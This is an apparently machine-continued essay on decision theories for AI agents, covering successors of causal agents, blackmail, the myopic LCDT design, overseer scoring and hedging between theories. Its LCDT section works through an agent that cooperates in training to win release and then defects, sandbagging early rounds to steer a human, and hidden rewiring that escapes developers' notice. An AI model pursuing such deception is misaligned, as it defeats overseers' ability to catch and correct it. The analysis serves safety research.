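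Both are partly right, because they have different opponents in mind. Suppose the CDT agent can build either a soft successor, which offers $9.99, or a firm one, which never offers more than $5. Let q be the agent's probability that the responder will demand $9.99 whatever it builds. Otherwise, the responder will look at the successor and accept $5 from a firm one. A soft successor earns 1 cent either way, while a firm one earns (1 − q) × $5 on average. The firm one is better unless q is above 99.8%, so a CDT agent builds the soft one only if it is almost certain that the responder will demand $9.99 regardless.

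Cohen has the stronger argument here, because the CDT agent has little reason to be so certain about an opponent that doesn't exist yet and will read the successor's code. The successor's firmness then affects what the opponent demands, and causal reasoning takes that effect into account. If the opponent rejects $5 from a firm successor, it also gets nothing, so it gains from being stubborn only if the CDT agent gives in.

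The position is different if the opponent has the original code, has predicted from it that the CDT agent will give in, and has bound itself to its demand. Nothing the CDT agent builds now will cause the demand to fall, so q really is close to 1. The opponent doesn't need to identify anyone's offspring, because it only has to commit against one agent whose code it has read and whatever replaces that agent. This is Retro Blackmail again, and Cohen's point about ancestry doesn't answer it. Nobody has shown that advanced agents would bind themselves like this, or specified an LDT agent fully enough to check.

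A lot therefore depends on whether the opponent can learn what the original agent was. Linda Linsefors, one of the researchers behind the work on learning in Newcomb-like environments, suggested that the successor could hide its history or pretend it had always followed LDT. The same difficulty came up in an earlier online discussion, where one participant imagined an alien AI that commits itself to starting a war with any AI descended from a CDT agent unless that AI hands over 99% of its resources. Another asked how the alien could prove to the CDT agent what code it was running. The CDT agent might have to lend the alien trusted hardware to watch it make this commitment, and could rewrite itself before handing the hardware over.

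The first participant suggested that a powerful enough AI might work out another AI's code by simulating the universe from its beginning. Others objected that the AI still wouldn't know which part of the simulated universe it was in, and that quantum physics appears to contain real randomness, which would spoil the calculation. These objections make the threat from an AI with no copy of the code look remote, but they don't apply when a company's rival has a copy of last year's model.

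Cohen also argued that an agent will have no one to bargain with if it is the first of its kind and becomes powerful enough to prevent any challenger from arising, though he admitted that relying on this defence would concede a lot. One system in history might be in that position, but a commercial agent among thousands would not. Yudkowsky accepted that people might get away with using a CDT agent for a narrow first task, but not if it could freely rewrite itself.

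### Agents beyond causal reach

A CDT agent and all its successors will miss the gains from cooperating with similar agents they cannot affect. Imagine two civilisations so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Each can spend one unit of resources on something the other values at three. If they reason alike, either both spend the unit and each gains two, or both keep it. A CDT agent keeps the unit because its choice cannot affect the other civilisation, and it has no reason to build a successor that would spend it. An agent that follows EDT or FDT spends the unit if it thinks the two civilisations reason similarly enough.

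The commenter who had criticised Cohen's definition thought this could matter more than anything else. If there are a great many such places, they may hold most of the value that anyone could create, and a CDT agent would create none of it except by accident.

Cohen replied that people should first work out how to avoid destroying the world they can affect. He also thought there was nothing to lose, since nobody can influence places they have no causal contact with. A person can change which algorithm their brain runs, but not what any algorithm outputs, which is a matter of mathematics. He suggested that perhaps 0.1% of AI safety resources should go to the question, and thought even that seemed high. He admitted that, consistent with his view, he would defect against his own twin. He would prefer to be someone who cooperated, but saw no way to become one "without lobotomizing myself".

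The commenter agreed that nobody can change mathematics but said he would cooperate anyway. He compared Cohen's argument to a man reasoning that the future is already fixed and walking off a cliff. He argued that if physics is deterministic, only one action was ever possible, and the alternatives a causal agent compares are as imaginary as the ones in FDT. Cohen thought the causal agent's alternatives were much less imaginary, because the world would be different if he acted differently, but mathematics would not.

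This disagreement affects what people should build. The disagreement about Newcomb's problem mostly doesn't, because causalists and evidentialists both want to install a one-boxer if the predictor hasn't yet read the code. But a designer who accepts CDT sees no benefit in an agent that cooperates with the distant civilisations, while one who accepts EDT may see an enormous benefit. No experiment can settle this, because no one will ever observe what happened there.

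If the designer measures loss by her client's money, the loss from not cooperating is zero. That loss is harder to dismiss if she is building something that will control a large share of humanity's resources. A CDT agent will report that it has lost nothing whether or not CDT is the right theory. A cautious designer would therefore avoid making the choice of decision theory permanent, but a CDT agent that can freely modify itself may well make it permanent.

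### Whether different starting points lead to the same place

In 2026, Eli Tyre asked in an online forum why the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had treated decision theory as something to solve before anyone built a powerful AI. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, had recently described the worry that an AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats from agents it had no contact with, lose a race to make commitments, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Tyre was surprised because the institute had imagined a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it was superintelligent, and had expected many of its original parts to be faulty. He asked why the AI couldn't replace its decision theory too.

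Yudkowsky's answer in 2018 was that there is more than one stable end point, and that CDT leads to Son-of-CDT, not to FDT. He compared decision theories to utility functions, because an AI that becomes more competent may still never acquire the decision theory or utility function its makers wanted. Another answer in the discussion was that the institute wanted to describe an agent that is part of its environment and has no wish to replace its own way of deciding, which requires a decision theory. Bensinger's reason was to clear up confusion about what good decisions are, not to find a rule to install.

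The participants disagreed about how much the end points differ. One thought decision theories were more like values than factual beliefs, so intelligent agents needn't converge on one. Another found this extremely unlikely, since greater intelligence would surely lead an agent to cooperate reliably with its copies. The first agreed that CDT agents would change themselves to cooperate with a twin, but said that they and EDT agents would still turn into different things. A third pointed out that CDT agents would change themselves to cooperate only with twins whose actions depended causally on the change.

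In this table, the updateless agent takes account of correlations as well as causes, and the evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's choice. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

| Situation | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent | Updateless agent |
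|---|---|---|---|
| Twin, copied after the replacement | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Twin, copied before the replacement | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Similar agents beyond causal reach | ignore them | cooperate | cooperate |
| Counterfactual mugging, with the coin toss and the prediction still to come | pay | pay | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, when the parent had already seen heads | refuse | refuse | pay |

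All three agree in the first and fourth rows, where everything that matters happens after the replacement. The starting theory makes little difference for an agent that replaces itself early and deals only with people who meet it later.

The participant who expected convergence compared the situation to Bayesian reasoning. Two people who start with different probabilities will usually move closer together as they see the same evidence, but someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it. Starting points therefore fall into classes, and people who start in the same class converge. He guessed that real minds would all fall into one class of decision theories, but said that he wasn't confident and that nobody had studied this. The comparison is apt, and it counts against relying on CDT as a starting point, because a CDT agent gives no weight to correlations with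 what has already happened, and no amount of further causal reasoning will change that.

A commenter in another discussion argued that only a completely updateless agent is stable, since any agent that acts on its latest beliefs will sometimes wish it had committed itself to a course of action earlier. But an updateless agent has to keep using the probabilities it started with, and it may have known very little then. The same commenter doubted that real agents would become completely updateless, because they are more like bundles of habits than maximisers of a single formula.

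### Leaving the choice of theory to the agent

An agent might also ask whether its decision theory is right, as philosophers do, and not just calculate which replacement has the highest expected utility under its present rule. Such an agent could in principle move from CDT to FDT because it found the arguments for FDT convincing. Wei Dai said he didn't know why MIRI hadn't adopted something like this as its ideal. He wrote in 2019 that any theory people come up with may have a flaw that other agents can exploit, so it seemed better to him to use superhuman amounts of computation for philosophy before using them to follow any particular theory.

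Yudkowsky rejected the idea in 2012. He thought it very unreliable to claim that a program will answer a philosophical question correctly if its author has no idea how to answer it. He argued that such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would answer them, and that anyone who did know could probably answer them with little computing power. He compared such a claim to announcing a program that needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

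This is a strong objection to writing such a program by hand. It is weaker against a system that learns from people how to reason, since someone can train a capable philosopher without knowing what the philosopher will conclude. The designer would still have no list of correct answers to check the system's work against.

An agent that plans to correct its decision theory later can make serious mistakes while it is still working out the correction. Wei Dai is more worried about subtle mistakes of this kind than about an AI settling on CDT or Son-of-CDT. In his example, an AI spends too long simulating another agent before they bargain. This gives the other agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favours it, since it knows that the AI will see the commitment and have to work around it. The AI may realise what it should have done only when it is too late.

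The participant who compared decision theories to values suggested a compromise in which an AI could avoid actions that make sense only under theories people might reject on reflection, and help people work out which theory they accept. He had no opinion on whether this was more promising for decision theories than for values. The compromise would at least delay the irreversible choices, but the AI would have to recognise which of its actions depend on a disputed theory.

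A designer who lets her agent replace itself also has to consider whether her evidence that it is safe still applies to its successor. One writer objected that an agent's successor is opaque, because people have to predict both what the agent will turn into and what the new agent will do. Another replied that this shouldn't matter, because if people trust an agent's decisions, they should trust its decision to replace itself, and if they don't, they are in trouble whether or not it does so.

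A designer who relies on a decision theory with known failures trusts it only in certain situations, and choosing a successor may not be one of them. Her error bounds and test results apply to the original rule and no longer hold once a different program is running. She would have to repeat the tests on each successor before it took over, and the agent would have to let her.

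## Keeping an agent within the cases its theory handles

A designer who can't perfect her agent's decision theory can try to limit the agent so that it never encounters, or never thinks about, the cases where the theory fails. Similarly, an engineer who designed a vehicle using Newton's formulas could add a device that keeps the vehicle slow enough for the formulas to be accurate.

### Yudkowsky's conditions for a causal agent

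In his 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky said that people could plausibly get away with using causal decision theory (CDT) in an agent built for one limited task, if the agent thinks only about things near it in space, time and probability and is not superintelligent across all domains. It should also be unable to modify itself freely, so that it keeps these properties. He didn't say which failure each condition removes, but the failures described so far suggest an answer.

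| Condition | Failures it removes | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| near in space | threats and bribes from distant agents, including any that might be simulating it | tell it different stories about distant agents and see whether its choices change |
| near in time | bargains with agents that don't exist yet | offer it rewards that arrive after its time limit |
| near in probability | Pascal's mugging and other long shots | raise a promised reward while keeping its probability below the limit |
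| not superintelligent in every domain | contests in which agents simulate each other and race to commit themselves | measure how well it predicts other agents |
| no free self-modification | turning into Son-of-CDT, or removing its other limits | compare the running code with the released code, and log every program it starts |

If the designer wrote the agent's planner herself, she can read the limits on space, time and probability in the code. If she trained the agent, she must infer them from its behaviour, and her tests cover only the stories and promises she thought of. The condition about domains is hard to meet with a language model because it learns about many subjects from its training text. Like any such cutoff, the probability limit can let many small risks add up to a large one.

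An agent that meets all of Yudkowsky's conditions can still fail in local situations. The seller in the Adversarial Offer is nearby, made her prediction yesterday and certainly exists, so the agent will still buy a box from her and lose 25 cents on average. Copies of the agent that share a server will still overuse it. The conditions suit an agent that does one job in a closed laboratory. If the agent trades with strangers, its designer also has to stop it from dealing with people who can read or run its code.

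### Understanding one step beyond

Yudkowsky also argued that people should understand logical decision theories such as FDT before they build even a limited causal agent. He reasoned that if you write the most sophisticated program you can, you won't be clever enough to debug it, so you should understand the theory one step more sophisticated than the one you use.

He compared two methods of sorting a list, mergesort and quicksort. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug more than one who chose mergesort because it was the best method she thought she could grasp. The first programmer has what he called "conceptual error margin". Similarly, someone who understands why a causal agent loses to certain opponents can work out what the agent must not be allowed to think about.

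Physicists have this kind of margin with Newton's mechanics because they can calculate its errors from Einstein's. But when they had only Fermi's theory of beta decay to work from, they greatly overestimated the range in which it would hold.

Decision theorists are only partly in this position. FDT isn't fully specified, and experts don't agree that it is an improvement. A designer can still learn a lot by comparing theories when none is clearly the best, and the earlier bound on the loss from choosing wrongly between CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) came from such a comparison. But comparing two theories can't reveal a failure they share. Someone who knew only CDT and EDT might see nothing wrong with what both recommend in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, because she would need an updateless theory to notice what it costs. Yudkowsky's advice therefore seems right, although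 for now following it will give a designer a list of things to avoid rather than a table of errors.

### LCDT: a deliberately wrong model

An agent that considers only nearby things can still deceive the people near it. For example, it might behave well in training so that its developers release it. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) try to prevent this with LCDT ("Lonely CDT"), which gives the agent a false picture of what its actions can cause.

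An LCDT agent starts with an ordinary causal model. When it makes a decision, it cuts the last link in every path that leads from its act to a decision by any other agent, or to a later decision of its own. It then chooses as if it couldn't influence those decisions. Suppose one other agent will make a decision d after the LCDT agent acts, and let V(a, d) be the expected utility if the LCDT agent does a and the other does d. A causal agent maximises

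Σ P(d | do(a)) · V(a, d)

and an LCDT agent maximises

Σ P₀(d) · V(a, d)

where P₀(d) is the same whatever a is. To get P₀(d), the agent uses a fixed guess about its own behaviour and works out how the other would respond on average. It makes the cut only while deciding, so it can still learn how people really react to it.

Here is a small version of one of their test problems. An agent faces the same choice in training and after release, and can't tell which is which. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and the run ends. If it cooperates in training, an overseer lets it through to release, where defecting is worth 4 and cooperating is worth 0. An agent that cooperates with probability p gets

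(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p)

on average. This is greatest at p = 3/8, where it is about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting. A causal agent can therefore do well by sometimes hiding its intentions. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does in training will affect the overseer, so it considers only the case after release and always defects. That sounds worse, but it means that the developers see the bad behaviour in training and can correct it. Hubinger described the aim as an agent that defects after release only if it also defects in training.

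In another of their problems, an agent plays ten rounds. It gets 1 for matching a choice that a human is about to make in each of the first nine rounds, and 20 for a match in the tenth. If the agent deliberately fails all nine, the human will copy it in the tenth. Otherwise the human will choose at random between two options in the tenth, so the agent has a one-in-two chance of matching. Playing honestly, by trying to match in every round, has an expected total of 9 + 10 = 19, while deliberately failing the first nine gives 20. Agents that follow CDT or EDT deliberately fail, while an LCDT agent plays honestly.

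An LCDT agent also sees no point in rewriting itself, because it thinks it can't influence its later decisions. Similarly, it would refuse to pay a blackmailer because it thinks paying won't change what he does. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher would foresee this and not use his virus. But he could write a simple program that releases the virus unless the money arrives. If the agent doesn't count the program as an agent, it will think that paying can prevent the release, and it will pay.

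### Objections to LCDT

Shimi and Hubinger admit that the agent's false beliefs severely limit what it can do. It can't even ask a person to open a door, because it thinks asking will make no difference. They would mainly use the agent to simulate other systems. Their main example is HCH, an imagined process in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated people, who can consult further simulated people. Predicting HCH's answer doesn't require influencing anyone.

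LCDT's guarantees also depend on the agent's model marking which parts of the world are agents. They fail if the model represents a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of them marked as an agent. Koen Holtman, who has designed related agents, pointed out that a learned model might fail to separate people from the vases and conveyor belts around them. He thought imperfect marking would still suppress some manipulation, and considered LCDT a useful but imperfect safety mechanism, about as good as making an agent care only about the very near future.

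Joe Collman raised a deeper problem in the discussion of the post. Suppose an LCDT agent is deciding whether to burn a man's kite. It expects the man to move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, each with probability one third. Since the agent can't believe that it affects his decision, it must still expect him to be flying the kite after the kite has burned. Hubinger accepted this consequence because the contradiction appears only while the agent is deciding. Holtman thought the model would still return an answer, in which the man goes through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there, but he agreed that a strange model could lead to strange actions.

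For example, the agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its future self will keep producing the same output. More generally, Collman worried that the agent would do great harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that the developers would see this in training and correct it. That is a good answer for deleted files, which they can restore, but not for mistakes they can't undo.

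Collman also noticed that the agent can change the effects of people's decisions without influencing the decisions themselves. If it expects someone to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. Adam Shimi answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an observer could catch it. Collman agreed that this mattered but thought that developers who corrected each trick they noticed might be left with an agent that used only the tricks they hadn't noticed.

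Even simulating HCH may be a problem. The simulation has to contain something like agents, and if the LCDT agent marks them as agents, it will misjudge how changes to the simulation affect the result. Hubinger called this a real concern. Another commenter imagined a hostile agent that runs 1,000 simulated copies of the LCDT agent and rewards each copy for some act. If the LCDT agent thinks it is probably one of the copies, it may perform the act in the real world too. Cutting links to agents doesn't help, because a simple program can hand out the rewards.

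LCDT is better thought of as a way to build a simulator than as a general decision theory. Newton's theory makes only small errors within its intended domain, but an LCDT agent is completely wrong about its influence on people even there. It is safe only in jobs where that influence doesn't matter.

### Leaving the decision theory to an overseer

A designer who doesn't want to rely on her agent's decision theory can have an overseer score each act and have the agent maximise the score. Oesterheld calls such an agent approval-directed. As described earlier, the overseer's formula determines the agent's choice if the overseer sees only the act, and the agent's own rule determines it if the overseer sees the result. The table gives the outcome in Newcomb's problem for every combination.

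| Agent's rule | Overseer's formula | Overseer sees only the act | Overseer sees the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | EDT | one box | two boxes |
| CDT | CDT | two boxes | two boxes |
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |
| EDT | CDT | two boxes | one box |

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees only the act and scores it with the evidential formula, she gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The score then depends only on the act, so causal and evidential agents both take one box. If she instead counts the money in the chosen boxes afterwards, a causal agent takes both, because it thinks it can't affect what is in the opaque box, while an evidential agent still takes one.

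A causalist overseer who sees only the agent's act agrees with an evidentialist that an agent that has taken both boxes probably has about $1,000. But if she scores acts by estimates like this, she teaches the agent to take one box, which she thinks is a mistake. To teach it to take both boxes, she has to score acts by a formula that she knows misstates how much money the agent made.

The agent's choice depends on the overseer's beliefs as well as her formula. If she thinks the predictor is guessing at random, the evidential formula gives an expected payoff of $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both even if it knows that the predictor is excellent. Oesterheld rules this out by assuming that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, which probably won't be true if the agent is very capable.

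Real overseers will often see only some results. Suppose the overseer scores a causal agent by the evidential formula, except in a random share of cases, when she counts the money. The agent expects one box to score $799,000 more when she doesn't count and two boxes to score $1,000 more when she does, so it takes one box unless she counts in more than 799 cases out of 800. If she instead scores an evidential agent by the causal formula, it takes both boxes unless she counts in more than one case in 800. Occasional inspection can therefore change which theory the whole system follows.

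If a designer wants the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent, Oesterheld advises having the overseer assign the reward before observing anything new. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer will look at both the act and the world, the designer has to give the overseer and the agent the same decision theory. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world. It doesn't cover the purely logical link between two copies of a program, though Oesterheld expects the result to extend to such cases.

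This design lets people change the overseer's formula without rebuilding the agent, but it doesn't combine well with LCDT. An LCDT agent believes it can't affect a human overseer's score, so it has no preference between acts. The score would have to come from a program that the LCDT agent doesn't regard as an agent.

### Rules for switching between theories

A designer could also give her agent several theories and a rule for switching between them. Suppose it normally uses CDT but switches to EDT when dealing with a good predictor. It will then take one box in Newcomb's problem and refuse the Adversarial Offer. But it will also pay in XOR blackmail, because the letter-writer is a good predictor, whereas an agent that always used CDT would refuse.

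The designer could add an exception for blackmail, but she would then have to define blackmail. Opponents can also exploit the switching rule. If a seller whose predictions are right 99% of the time convinces the agent that she is barely better than chance, the agent will apply CDT and buy her boxes. The switching rule takes the agent's beliefs, values and options and says which option to choose, so it is itself a decision theory, with its own known failures.

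A designer choosing between switching rules needs a standard for judging them, and experts may disagree about that standard too, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, finds the same problem for designers choosing a method for an AI's moral decisions. She argues that existing proposals for where to stop the regress are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and offers a new one.

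The disagreement between theories sometimes shrinks toward zero as the regress continues. Suppose two theories give different values for an act, and each candidate rule at the next level takes a weighted average of the two. If every rule gives each value a weight of at least 10%, the new values differ by at most 80% of the original gap. If the same is true at every level, the gap falls to at most about 1% of its original size after 20 levels, and it hardly matters where the designer stops after that. But a rule that follows the most probable theory gives the other no weight, so the guarantee fails if such a rule is among the candidates. Convergence also doesn't show that the resulting value is correct.

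Physicists also switch between theories, but they mostly avoid this regress. An engineer who doubts Newton's formulas doesn't need a further theory to decide whether to trust Einstein's, because Einstein's are at least as accurate at every speed. If she switches too early, she does a harder calculation than she needed to, whereas an agent that switches too early from CDT to EDT may pay a blackmailer.

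The program itself has no regress, because any finite stack of rules is one larger rule, which the designer can test like any other. She could also end the stack by having the agent work out what several theories recommend, act if they agree, and ask its owner if they don't. An agent that compared CDT and EDT would ask about both the Adversarial Offer and XOR blackmail. If a trading agent receives a million offers a year and the theories disagree about 1% of them, its owner will have to answer about 27 questions a day. An opponent could make that number much larger by deliberately sending offers on which the theories disagree.

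The agent only needs to compare the theories' answers to the problem it faces. A general description of where the theories disagree would be more useful, because the designer could plan for those cases in advance. *Splitting Decision Theories*, a forum post, calls the set of all problems on which two theories disagree split(DT₁, DT₂). According to the post, nobody can yet describe such a set completely because decision problems have no shared notation, a situation it compares to the study of algorithms before anyone had defined a universal computer. Oesterheld replied that such a description still wouldn't show which theory had failed, since defining what counts as winning nearly amounts to choosing a decision theory.

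An agent that asks its owner only when its theories disagree will also miss the failures those theories share. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, it would take both boxes without asking, because the theories agree.

### Hedging between theories

Instead of switching, an agent could give every theory some influence on every choice. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, argue that someone who is unsure which decision theory is right should hedge. One way to do so is to maximise

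c · V_E(a) + (1 − c) · V_C(a)

where c is the agent's credence in EDT, 1 − c is its credence in CDT, and V_E(a) and V_C(a) are the expected utilities that the two theories assign to the act.

Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT values one box at 9.9 lives and two boxes at 1.1, a lead of 8.8. CDT favours two boxes by one life. The agent should therefore take one box if

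8.8c > 1 − c

which is true when c is above about 10%. An agent that thinks CDT is almost nine times as likely to be right as EDT will still do what EDT recommends.

The case for hedging is strongest when one theory rates the options equally. Suppose the transparent box is empty and the opaque box may hold $1 million. CDT rates taking only the opaque box and taking both equally, while EDT favours taking only the opaque box by $980,000. Even someone who is 90% sure of CDT seems to have every reason to take just that box. If the transparent box instead holds $980,000, EDT rates the options equally and CDT favours taking both, so even someone who is 90% sure of EDT should take both. Someone who simply followed the correct theory would have a reason for only one of these choices, because that theory rates the options equally in the other case.

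Hedging requires a common scale for the two theories. This requirement is a serious problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, because moral theories disagree about what is valuable. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that EDT and CDT can share one utility function and differ only in the probabilities they use.

### When the highest stakes take over

An altruistic agent cares about lives saved anywhere, and there may be many similar agents elsewhere or in the future who face similar choices. Under EDT, the agent's choice is evidence about theirs, so their patients also affect which option is better, whereas under CDT they don't. If the agent's credence in EDT is only 1%, the stakes under EDT have to grow by a factor of 11.25 before it takes one box. If taking one box makes each similar agent one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 such agents are enough.

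The future could contain far more than that. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. If that many agents faced the same choice with the same slight correlation, a credence in EDT of little more than one in a quadrillion would be enough to make the agent act as EDT recommends. In an infinite universe, on some accounts of how to compare infinite values, any credence above zero would be enough. The agent's near-certainty that CDT is right would then have no effect on what it did, so it would no longer be hedging in any ordinary sense.

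"The Evidentialist's Wager" considers the objection that its common scale unfairly favours EDT, and replies with a version of Newcomb's problem in which CDT has the higher stakes. A donor can take a box with $10,000 for charity as well as a box that may hold $20,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives his winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as hers does good. CDT favours taking both boxes by $10,000, while EDT favours taking one by only $4,800, half of what it would be without the twin. The paper expects such cases to be rare.

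That reply shows that the scale isn't biased, but the difficulty remains. A theory that is almost certainly wrong can still determine what the agent does if its stakes are high enough, much as an unlikely promise can in Pascal's mugging. A designer can limit this by bounding the agent's utility. If the best and worst outcomes differ by R, a theory with credence c can add at most cR to the case for any act. The bound has to be tight to help, as it does in Pascal's mugging.

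She could also refuse to give a bad theory any credence. *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives…*, a reply to the wager, argues that a theory deserves no credence if it clearly gives the wrong answer in a fair problem, and that EDT does so in XOR blackmail. A commenter worried that such a standard might rule out every theory unless it was restricted to fair problems. Given Skalse's recipe for counterexamples, it may rule out every theory even with that restriction.

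Hedging does not always favour EDT either. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) uses the same general approach to argue for CDT. MacAskill and colleagues also accept that the regress applies to hedging, since someone can doubt whether to hedge at all, and they regard that question as open.

A designer can work out what a hedging agent would do without deciding whether hedging is rational. The table uses the earlier cases in their original form, without distant agents. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer is sure that the seller expected a sale and thinks she was equally likely to have predicted either box.

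| Problem | CDT favours | EDT favours | The agent follows EDT if its credence in EDT is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | two boxes, by $1,000 | one box, by $979,000 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial Offer | buying, by $0.50 | refusing, by $0.25 | 67% |
| XOR blackmail | refusing, by $1,000 | paying, by $999,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that gives causal and evidential decision theory (EDT) a credence of one half each takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as many designers would want. But it also buys from the seller, as a causal agent would, and pays the blackmailer, as an evidential agent would. No credence avoids both losses, because the agent refuses to buy only if its credence in EDT is above 67%, and refuses to pay only if that credence is at most 0.1%.
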